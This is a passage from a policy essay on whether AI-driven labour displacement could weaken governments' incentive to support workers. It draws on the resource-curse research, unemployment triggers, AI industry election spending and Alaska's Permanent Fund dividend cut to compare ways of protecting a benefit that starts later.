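Capital moves between countries much more easily than workers do. Suppose a country taxes an AI company's profit of 100 at 30%, and a neighboring country offers 10%. If the company would otherwise leave, the first country is better off matching the offer and collecting 10 than collecting nothing. The neighbor then has a reason to offer 5%. Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens and creative accounting to defeat many capital taxes unless countries cooperate. The largest digital multinationals already pay tax rates well below the OECD average of 20.2%, according to Windfall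 Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*.

A government in this position depends on a few companies staying as much as it once depended on millions of people working. The companies would then have the bargaining power that workers lost.

Some taxes are harder to escape. A consumption tax applies where the customer lives, so a country can tax a foreign AI service. Land can't move, but Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 5% of all income comes from natural resources, so taxing them would raise limited revenue. A government could also make a charge harder to evade by selling permits before anyone builds robots or computers.

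### Whether states neglect people they don't need to tax

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that most governments wouldn't look after workers if they didn't need workers' taxes. They think powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can help decide who stays in power. A state that educates an engineer gets some of the cost back in taxes on her salary. If AI does the engineering, the state loses that reason to fund her education.

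Drago and Laine base their argument on rentier states, which are funded mainly by income from a resource such as oil. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In the tax example above, capital's share rises from 25% to 43%.

Much of the statistical debate about rentier states goes back to *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001). Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using democracy ratings from 0 to 10. Countries that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and each country's rating five years earlier. Exports on the scale of Kuwait's or Nigeria's lowered the rating by about 1.5 points. Food exports, which employ many people and bring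 the state little money, had no such effect.

One of Ross's explanations is a "taxation effect". Governments with enough oil money tax their people lightly, and people who pay little tax demand less say in government. Historians have found that rulers' attempts to raise taxes in early modern England and France led to demands for representation. But Ross also quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxes there had caused revolts, but found little evidence that they had led to pressure for democracy.

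Comparing countries with each other can mislead. A country with few other industries will look very dependent on oil, and whatever held back its industries may also have held back democracy. Comparing each country with its own past controls for such lasting differences. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reports in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo took this approach much further in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They gathered data covering well over a century and followed countries as their reliance on resources rose and fell. Greater reliance did not make countries less democratic, and in many tests it was associated with more democracy. But following a country over time can miss cases where oil props up a dictatorship that would otherwise have fallen, because the country's democracy rating stays the same. Haber and Menaldo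 tried to allow for this by comparing resource-rich countries with others in their region.

In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) considers there to be robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. That is a narrower claim than that oil destroys democracies. Andersen and Ross (2014) reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that oil hindered democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that foreign companies had been keeping.

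In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbors. Dunning's explanation is that oil money made the rich less afraid that poor voters would tax them. The same could happen with AI if the public owned much of it. If the government has to tax private owners instead, AI gives those owners more reason to fear voters.

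All of these studies measure democracy, but a government can be undemocratic and still support its people. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

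A comparison of two countries can't prove that explanation, but it shows that a state can fund itself with oil and still spend heavily on its people. If Eibl and Hertog are right, the comparison also supports premise 3, because Oman's people had another source of bargaining power when their ruler didn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to weaken that source too.

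### Norway, and how far oil resembles AI

Norway is the most encouraging case. It has put its oil income into a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 a person, and its people are among the best off in the world. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns that other countries may find this hard to copy, because Norway already had a stable democracy, working courts and an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

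Ross's earlier results fit this pattern. His model predicts that an oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy rating of a very poor country of 20 million people by 0.93 points. In a country ten times as rich, the drop would be only 0.16. He found no discernible harm in Norway, Britain or the United States.

This evidence gives some reason to expect established democracies to keep sharing. But Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, so it is not a rentier state in the strict sense, even though Drago and Laine call it one. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large resource income well while still depending on other taxes, but we can't infer from it what a democracy would do if it hardly needed its workers.

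Oil and AI both need a lot of capital and few workers, and both can give a few people control of a large income. But governments usually own the oil in their territory, while private companies own most leading AI models, so a state would have to tax AI's owners before it could fund itself from AI. An oil state still needs soldiers, police and officials. If AI could do those jobs too, people would lose more bargaining power than the citizens of any oil state have lost.

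The political setting also matters. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States, where the oil evidence is fairly reassuring, and in China, where the finding that oil money prolongs authoritarian rule is more relevant.

### Whether unemployment triggers would fire first

The order of events depends on how AI takes income from workers. If employers in the tax example dismiss a tenth of all workers and keep their wages as profit, the labor share falls from 60% to 54%. Unemployment jumps past 10%, enough to activate nearly every trigger proposed in 2026, while taxes on labor still supply 70% of the government's revenue. If employers instead cut everyone's pay by a tenth, tax revenue changes by the same amount, but no unemployment trigger activates.

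Governments still depend on workers' taxes. The American labor share has been falling since 2000, yet taxes on labor still supplied about three-quarters of federal revenue in 2023. At the tax rates in the example, they would provide less than half of revenue only after labor's share of income fell below 33%. Even if the share fell by a full point every year, more than twice its average pace since 2000, it would take 27 years to fall from 60% to 33%. A sudden wave of layoffs would set off the triggers long before then.

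A slow change is more dangerous because unemployment triggers can miss it. In Dynan and colleagues' most extreme scenario, labor and capital nearly exchange their shares of income over thirty years, but unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points, partly because many people leave the labor force. If unemployment started at 4.2%, it would end at 6.2%, so triggers set at 8.5% or 10% would never fire. If it rose steadily, even a 5.5% trigger would take almost twenty years to fire. Dynan and colleagues present the scenario as an illustration, without a probability, but it shows that premise 4 could hold for taxation without a surge in unemployment.

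A legislature could prepare for this case with a second trigger based on the share of revenue that comes from labor. Governments already collect the necessary figures. They would have to calculate the share at fixed tax rates, because otherwise an ordinary cut in payroll taxes could set off the trigger.

Governments may also have less financial reason to invest in workers before revenue changes. A child who starts school in 2027 won't pay much income tax until the 2040s. If officials expect AI to do most work by then, they have less financial reason to invest in her education now, even while taxes on workers like her parents fund most of the budget. But her parents can still vote for politicians who will pay for good schools, whatever she later earns.

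## Whether votes and early laws can protect a late benefit

Workers can still vote even if employers replace them with AI and governments replace the revenue from taxing their wages. If their votes still influence legislatures, a legislature can pass a benefit whenever people need it, and premise 4 matters much less. If votes lose influence as work loses its value, the public has to get the benefit into law before that happens, and the law has to stay in force until its trigger is met.

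### Voters who already live without work

The policy analyst Matt Bruenig sees little new in the problem and argues in *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026) that ordinary social democratic policies can handle AI's effects on the distribution of income. Welfare states already support many people who don't work. In 2017, 49% of Americans did no paid work, according to *The best way to eradicate poverty* (2018), a post from People's Policy Project, the think tank Bruenig founded. Children and people aged 65 or over made up 70% of this group, and most of the rest were disabled people, students or carers.

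Pensioners are the strongest example of people who get substantial support even though employers don't need their labor. Old-age benefits cut their poverty rate from 49.4% to 14.1%. Benefits reduce poverty less among disabled people, from 50.1% to 26.6%.

But today's workers pay for much of this support, and they accept the cost partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The owner of an AI company has no similar reason to expect to need unemployment benefits. Pensioners can also say that they paid in for decades, which a 22-year-old who has never found a job can't. Pensions therefore show that people outside work can hold large entitlements in a state that depends on workers, but they are weaker evidence about a state that doesn't.

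*We may miss the sweatshops*, a column in The Argument on AI and poor countries, predicts that electoral competition will push American politicians to share AI's gains at home if democratic institutions survive. It offers much less hope for the global poor, because rich countries have rarely made large, lasting transfers to poor ones. An unemployed American and a poor foreigner may both pay the US government nothing, but only the American can vote its leaders out. The comparison is rough, because national loyalty also explains some of the difference in how the government treats them.

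### The politics of a crisis

Job loss could create a majority for reform. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a 2026 essay, predicts a real backlash once unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. That threshold is admittedly speculative. It is based on estimates that each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so a two-point rise would have been enough to reverse the 2024 result. The effect extends well beyond the unemployed because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves.

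Unemployment would then still be well below triggers of 8.5% or 10%, so voters might demand help before it was due. That early demand would make a late benefit easier to protect.

Pressure from voters would be much less reassuring if displacement were slow. If a two-point rise were spread over thirty years, as in the most extreme scenario from Dynan and colleagues, it would reduce the vote share of the party in power by only about a quarter of a point in each presidential term, and few politicians would change their plans over a loss that small.

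A backlash may also produce something other than a benefit. Free Systems expects angry voters to demand bans on new data centers or on AI in whole industries, because politicians in a crisis use whatever ideas are already available. In a poll that Bruenig cites, 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17% preferred direct income support. Free Systems also points out that the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt the financial elite too, whereas in an AI boom the owners would be getting richer while the unemployed organized against them.

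The link between fear of AI and support for redistribution looks weak so far. For *What is Work For?* (2026), Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in June and July 2026, with just over 2,000 each in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked how likely AI was to replace them within ten years. Jacobs also sorted 6,224 workers by what they valued most in their jobs: purpose (33%), pay (26%), community (23%) or status (17%). Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

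The British part of the survey asked 1,498 workers about redistribution. Among those who valued community most, workers who feared replacement more also supported redistribution more. Each additional standard deviation of fear went with 0.12 standard deviations more support, roughly the difference between the 50th and 55th percentiles. The link was similar but less certain among workers who valued status. Jacobs found no reliable link among people who worked mainly for pay, though they already favored redistribution more than the others did. Across the four countries, fear of replacement had no clear link to voting for right-wing or populist parties.

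Workers who expected AI to take their own jobs held less negative views of its political effects, while those who expected it to damage jobs across their industry held much more negative views. Jacobs stresses that these are correlations, so pessimism about politics could be causing fear of AI rather than resulting from it. The Indian sample also overrepresents urban graduates.

Earlier waves of automation give further reason to doubt that votes will protect a late benefit. In the research Jacobs reviews, workers exposed to automation often moved toward right-wing populist parties that don't favor larger benefits, and generous welfare payments did little to prevent this. One possible reason is that a payment replaces the wage but not the standing or purpose that came with the job. Jacobs found that a fifth of workers would refuse to leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120% of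 their salary.

### When money shapes the vote

Votes could also lose influence even if everyone keeps the right to vote. *AI's Economic Peril* (Bell and Korinek, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which inequality gives rich people more political influence and makes the public more discontented. This weakens democratic institutions, which then do less to reduce inequality, so it grows again.

The danger of the loop depends on how much each round adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI moves 10% of national income to a small elite, which uses its new influence to win tax cuts worth another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total would level off near 20%. If each round were larger than the last, the total would keep growing until something else stopped it.

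Nobody knows the real ratio, but policy can lower it. In a later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), Bell and Korinek recommend public funding of campaigns, stronger unions and limits on staff moving between government and industry. But an elite that has already gained influence has strong reason to oppose such reforms, which is an argument for passing them early.

Cheap persuasion could weaken votes more directly by changing what people vote for. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

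Suppose an elite would gain 9 from abolishing a benefit, and moving opinion by *x* percentage points costs *x*²/100. If 70% of voters support the benefit, bringing support down to 50% costs 4, so the elite does it. If 85% support it, the 35-point shift would cost 12.25, so the elite leaves the benefit alone. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter. The 35-point shift then costs about 3.1, and even unanimous support wouldn't save the benefit, because a 50-point shift would cost 6.25.

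Kunievsky's main result is that an elite that may want a different policy later prefers a closely divided public, because a little persuasion can then change the majority. The result is less clear when two opposed elites take turns in power. Each then has some reason to build a large majority that its rival can't afford to overturn, so a party that supported a benefit could use the same persuasion technology to defend it. All of this assumes that spending reliably changes minds.

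The American elections of 2026 suggest that voting often doesn't protect a late benefit. The AI industry's super PACs wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The backers of the largest AI network, Leading the Future, include investors in OpenAI. A rival network, Public First, opposes the industry's campaign.

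Together the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, according to The Intercept's analysis as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost, but the spending provoked a backlash in both parties, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs changed tactics. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed lost anyway.

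Voters can evidently still defeat candidates whom the AI industry supports, although those candidates may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Counting wins may also understate the effect of the industry's spending, which can deter legislators without being repeated. A legislator who watched Bores lose may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that decision would not appear in any election result.

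The industry will also have more money at stake as it grows. A company that faces a tax of $10 billion a year gains by spending $100 million a year to oppose it if that lowers the chance of the tax by more than one percentage point. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has already concentrated capital and given the technology industry a stronger interest in influencing its regulators, which it can do without winning elections.

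### Enacting now and firing later

If voters might have less influence in the future, they can use their votes now to pass a law that takes effect later. Three groups of writers make versions of this argument, one for a tax, one for a benefit and one for a promise by AI companies.

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax, a percentage added to what consumers pay for a model's output. Each government would collect the tax where people use the AI, even if the model runs abroad, and cloud computing companies would check the AI companies' figures. Irwin, Wu and Barez think legislatures must pass such taxes before AI supplies most government revenue, because by then governments will have lost their incentive to look after citizens.

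Their evidence from oil states is too simple. They list Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty, although Oman has spent heavily on its people. Their remedy, a token tax, is also incomplete. It would give the government income from AI, making it less dependent on workers' taxes. To protect the public, the law has to settle who receives the money as well as who pays it.

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, an essay in Noema, Huang and Manning fear that voters will not support a basic income until the labor market has collapsed. The people who needed it would then have little bargaining power to keep the payments adequate or stable. A basic income would do more good if it started earlier, because people could use it to acquire skills and tools while they were still able to earn. Huang and Manning would also spread ownership of capital, on the model of the GI Bill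 of 1944, which helped American veterans pay for education, homes and businesses.

Free Systems is skeptical of social contracts that AI companies write in advance. It argues that lasting bargains come from conflict between groups with real power, and that the public has not yet decided what it wants. But it supports triggers that commit AI companies to share profits and compensate workers only if measured unemployment rises far enough. Executives who think mass unemployment is unlikely would expect to give up little by agreeing, and those who predict it have little reason to object to the public wanting insurance against it.

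Enacting the benefit early also makes it easier to win votes. As long as nobody knows whose jobs AI will take, almost any worker could lose theirs and has a reason to vote for insurance. If AI eventually displaces a tenth of the workforce, the other nine-tenths may then conclude that they are safe and would only be paying for someone else.

### The case for waiting

The same uncertainty makes it hard to write a good law. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* describes how, about a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said nobody should train as a radiologist. Radiologists are now in greater demand than ever. If Congress had created a special benefit for radiologists, the money would have gone to the wrong people. The article instead recommends strengthening general unemployment insurance, as does the Economic Policy Institute.

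Legislators may also choose a threshold that is never reached. In a survey that Free Systems discusses, economists forecast unemployment of only 6% in both 2030 and 2050, even if AI advanced rapidly. They expected a larger fall in the share of people who work or look for work, which an unemployment trigger would miss. A later legislature could lower the threshold, but it could also use that power to raise the threshold out of reach.

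Early taxes may also discourage investment. The Sling, a publication on competition policy, would impose a special levy on AI companies now despite this risk, then reduce it if fears about jobs prove exaggerated. A tax with a trigger should discourage investment less before it starts. If investors see a 20% chance that a 10% tax will start, it discourages them roughly as much as a 2% tax that is certain to start. Enacting a tax with a trigger early therefore discourages investment least when people think they are unlikely to need it.

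City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* warns that an AI-funded welfare state for people without work could create the underclass it is meant to prevent. This is a reason not to pay people to leave jobs that still exist, but it is a much weaker objection to a benefit that starts only after the jobs have gone.

These objections mostly concern paying or fixing the details too early. A legislature can avoid much of the problem by enacting a broad benefit with a trigger that also counts people who have left the workforce, but the law must still be in force when the trigger is met.

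### How Alaska cut its dividend

Alaska has tried to bind future politicians to share the income from a resource. In 1976 the state amended its constitution to put a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. In 1980 the legislature passed a law to pay residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, and the payments began in 1982. The law set the amount by formula, so legislators didn't have to decide it each year.

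The state stopped following the formula in 2016, when it had a large budget deficit. The legislature approved about $1.362 billion for dividends that year, following the formula, but Governor Bill Walker cut this to $695.65 million with a line-item veto, which lets a governor reduce one item in a budget. Legislators met in July but did not vote on overriding him, according to the court's opinion in Counsel Stack's *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). Each resident received $1,022 instead of $2,052, according to The Cordova Times, so a family of four lost about $4,100. The next year's dividend was $1,100 instead of the roughly $2,300 due under the formula.

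A sitting state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to set aside the fund's income for dividends permanently, without being subject to an annual veto (Justia, *Wielechowski v. Alaska*). In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. It ruled that without another constitutional amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" (quoted by infonews.ca).

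The ruling meant that Alaskans would receive nothing if politicians did nothing, because each year's payment needed a new appropriation. The governor could also reduce that appropriation without repealing anything. Alaskans had believed that they would be paid under the formula unless someone repealed it.

Ten years later the dividend is still small. The legislature set the 2026 payment at $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs, for nearly 600,000 people (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The fund has grown to $91.9 billion, or more than $150,000 for each recipient. It sent $3.8 billion to the state government (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026), and the year's payments to residents total less than a fifth of that.

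The fund has been so successful that it now provides about two-thirds of the revenue the legislature can spend freely. The dividend therefore competes with government services for the same money. A national fund that owned AI companies could face the same conflict if taxes on work declined and the government came to rely on the fund's income.

Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed ending the dividend with a single payment of $10,000 (Stone 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). That equals ten years of $1,000 dividends, and Alaskans born later would get nothing. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won the election and plans to amend the constitution's rules for the fund. Keithley (2026), who campaigns for the dividend, argues in the column *The fiscal amendment* that the amendment should also guarantee the payments. In 2021, a bipartisan legislative working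 group that Kreiss-Tomkins helped lead recommended constitutional certainty for the dividend.

Alaska stopped following its dividend formula under ordinary budget pressure, after the formula had worked for over thirty years. Its residents could still vote, and nearly all of them received the dividend, though some may have preferred a smaller payment to higher taxes or worse public services. The case therefore doesn't show what happens when the public has lost its power, but it is more worrying for a late benefit because the formula failed while the public still had that power.

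### Four kinds of protection

A legislature that wants its promise to last can make it harder to break in several ways. The table compares four.

| Protection | How opponents can undo it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | Repeal it, underfund it or raise the threshold | Recipients' votes in every election |
| Constitutional rule | Win the larger majority needed to amend it, or ignore it | Courts and officials who enforce it, and enough voters to block an amendment |
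| Assets in citizens' hands | Tax them, dilute them or seize them | Courts and officials who protect property |
| Many recipients with a stake | Cut payments gradually, or exclude one group at a time | Recipients who vote and act together |

A benefit created by an ordinary statute depends almost entirely on its recipients' continuing bargaining power, but the wording of the law can help protect it. If the law pays automatically, without an annual appropriation, opponents need a majority to stop it, and in the United States they usually need both houses of Congress and the president's signature. The slowness that keeps Congress from creating benefits in a recession would then help keep this one in place. If the law needs new money every year, as Alaska's did, the same slowness works against the recipients.

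A constitutional rule is stronger because a bare majority can't remove it. An amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a minority of voters could defend a benefit written there. But supporters would need the same large majorities to create the benefit or correct a bad threshold, so the details matter a great deal. A guaranteed payment of $1,000 would lose half its value in about 23 years if prices rose by 3% a year, so it would be safer to guarantee a share of a fund's income.

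Even a well-written constitution depends on people obeying it. Alaska's constitution has protected the fund, but the court read it as leaving the dividend to the legislature. Rulers with loyal courts and automated police could ignore a constitution. Constitutional protection lets the public rely on its past bargaining power for much longer than a statute does, but not indefinitely.

Citizens need the least continuing power to keep a benefit when it comes from assets they already own. A shareholder receives her part of the profit without asking a legislature for it, and a government that wants her share has to take it openly. If citizens hold the same shares as wealthy investors, they also have powerful allies, because a law that confiscates those shares or strips them of value hurts the investors too. A special class of "citizen shares" would lose this advantage, because a government could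 cancel them without touching other investors' shares.

Owners can still lose control in less visible ways. If citizens own 10 million of a company's 100 million shares and the company issues another 100 million to insiders at a low price, the citizens' stake falls from 10% to 5%. Citizens may also sell their shares, and a ban on sales would work only as long as the government enforced it.

Property can also fail to protect people who lack power. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* recommends the Homestead Act as a model for spreading ownership of AI. The act transferred 270 million acres of public land to settlers, many of whom gained an asset that no later legislature had to renew. CSIS acknowledges that this came at the expense of native peoples. They had lived on the land long before, but they couldn't make the government respect their claims. Ownership protects people best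 when the state needs them or when others who matter to the state own the same thing.

The fourth protection, a large number of recipients, is politically strong because recipients can vote, and it would be nearly worthless if their votes stopped counting. Its strength also depends on how much each recipient stands to lose. The 2016 veto cost each Alaskan about $1,000, which was painful but rarely ruinous. By the People's Policy Project's figures, about 35% of elderly Americans would fall into poverty without old-age benefits, so elderly people have much more reason to vote on that issue alone.

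A law that pays benefits only after a trigger is easiest to repeal before the trigger fires, when the public most needs it to stay in force. Nobody has yet received a payment that repeal would take away, and most voters may not know the law exists, while AI companies know exactly which tax they would have to pay.

If the government paid a small benefit from the start, the benefit would have defenders before it was needed. Paying every American $100 a year would cost about $34 billion annually. It would also give the government a tested list of recipients, so it could start larger payments sooner once they became due. As Alaska shows, a legislature that has to fund a payment every year can cut it, even if nearly everyone receives it. The $100 would be more secure if it came from shares registered in each recipient's name, because recipients would then own the source of the money.
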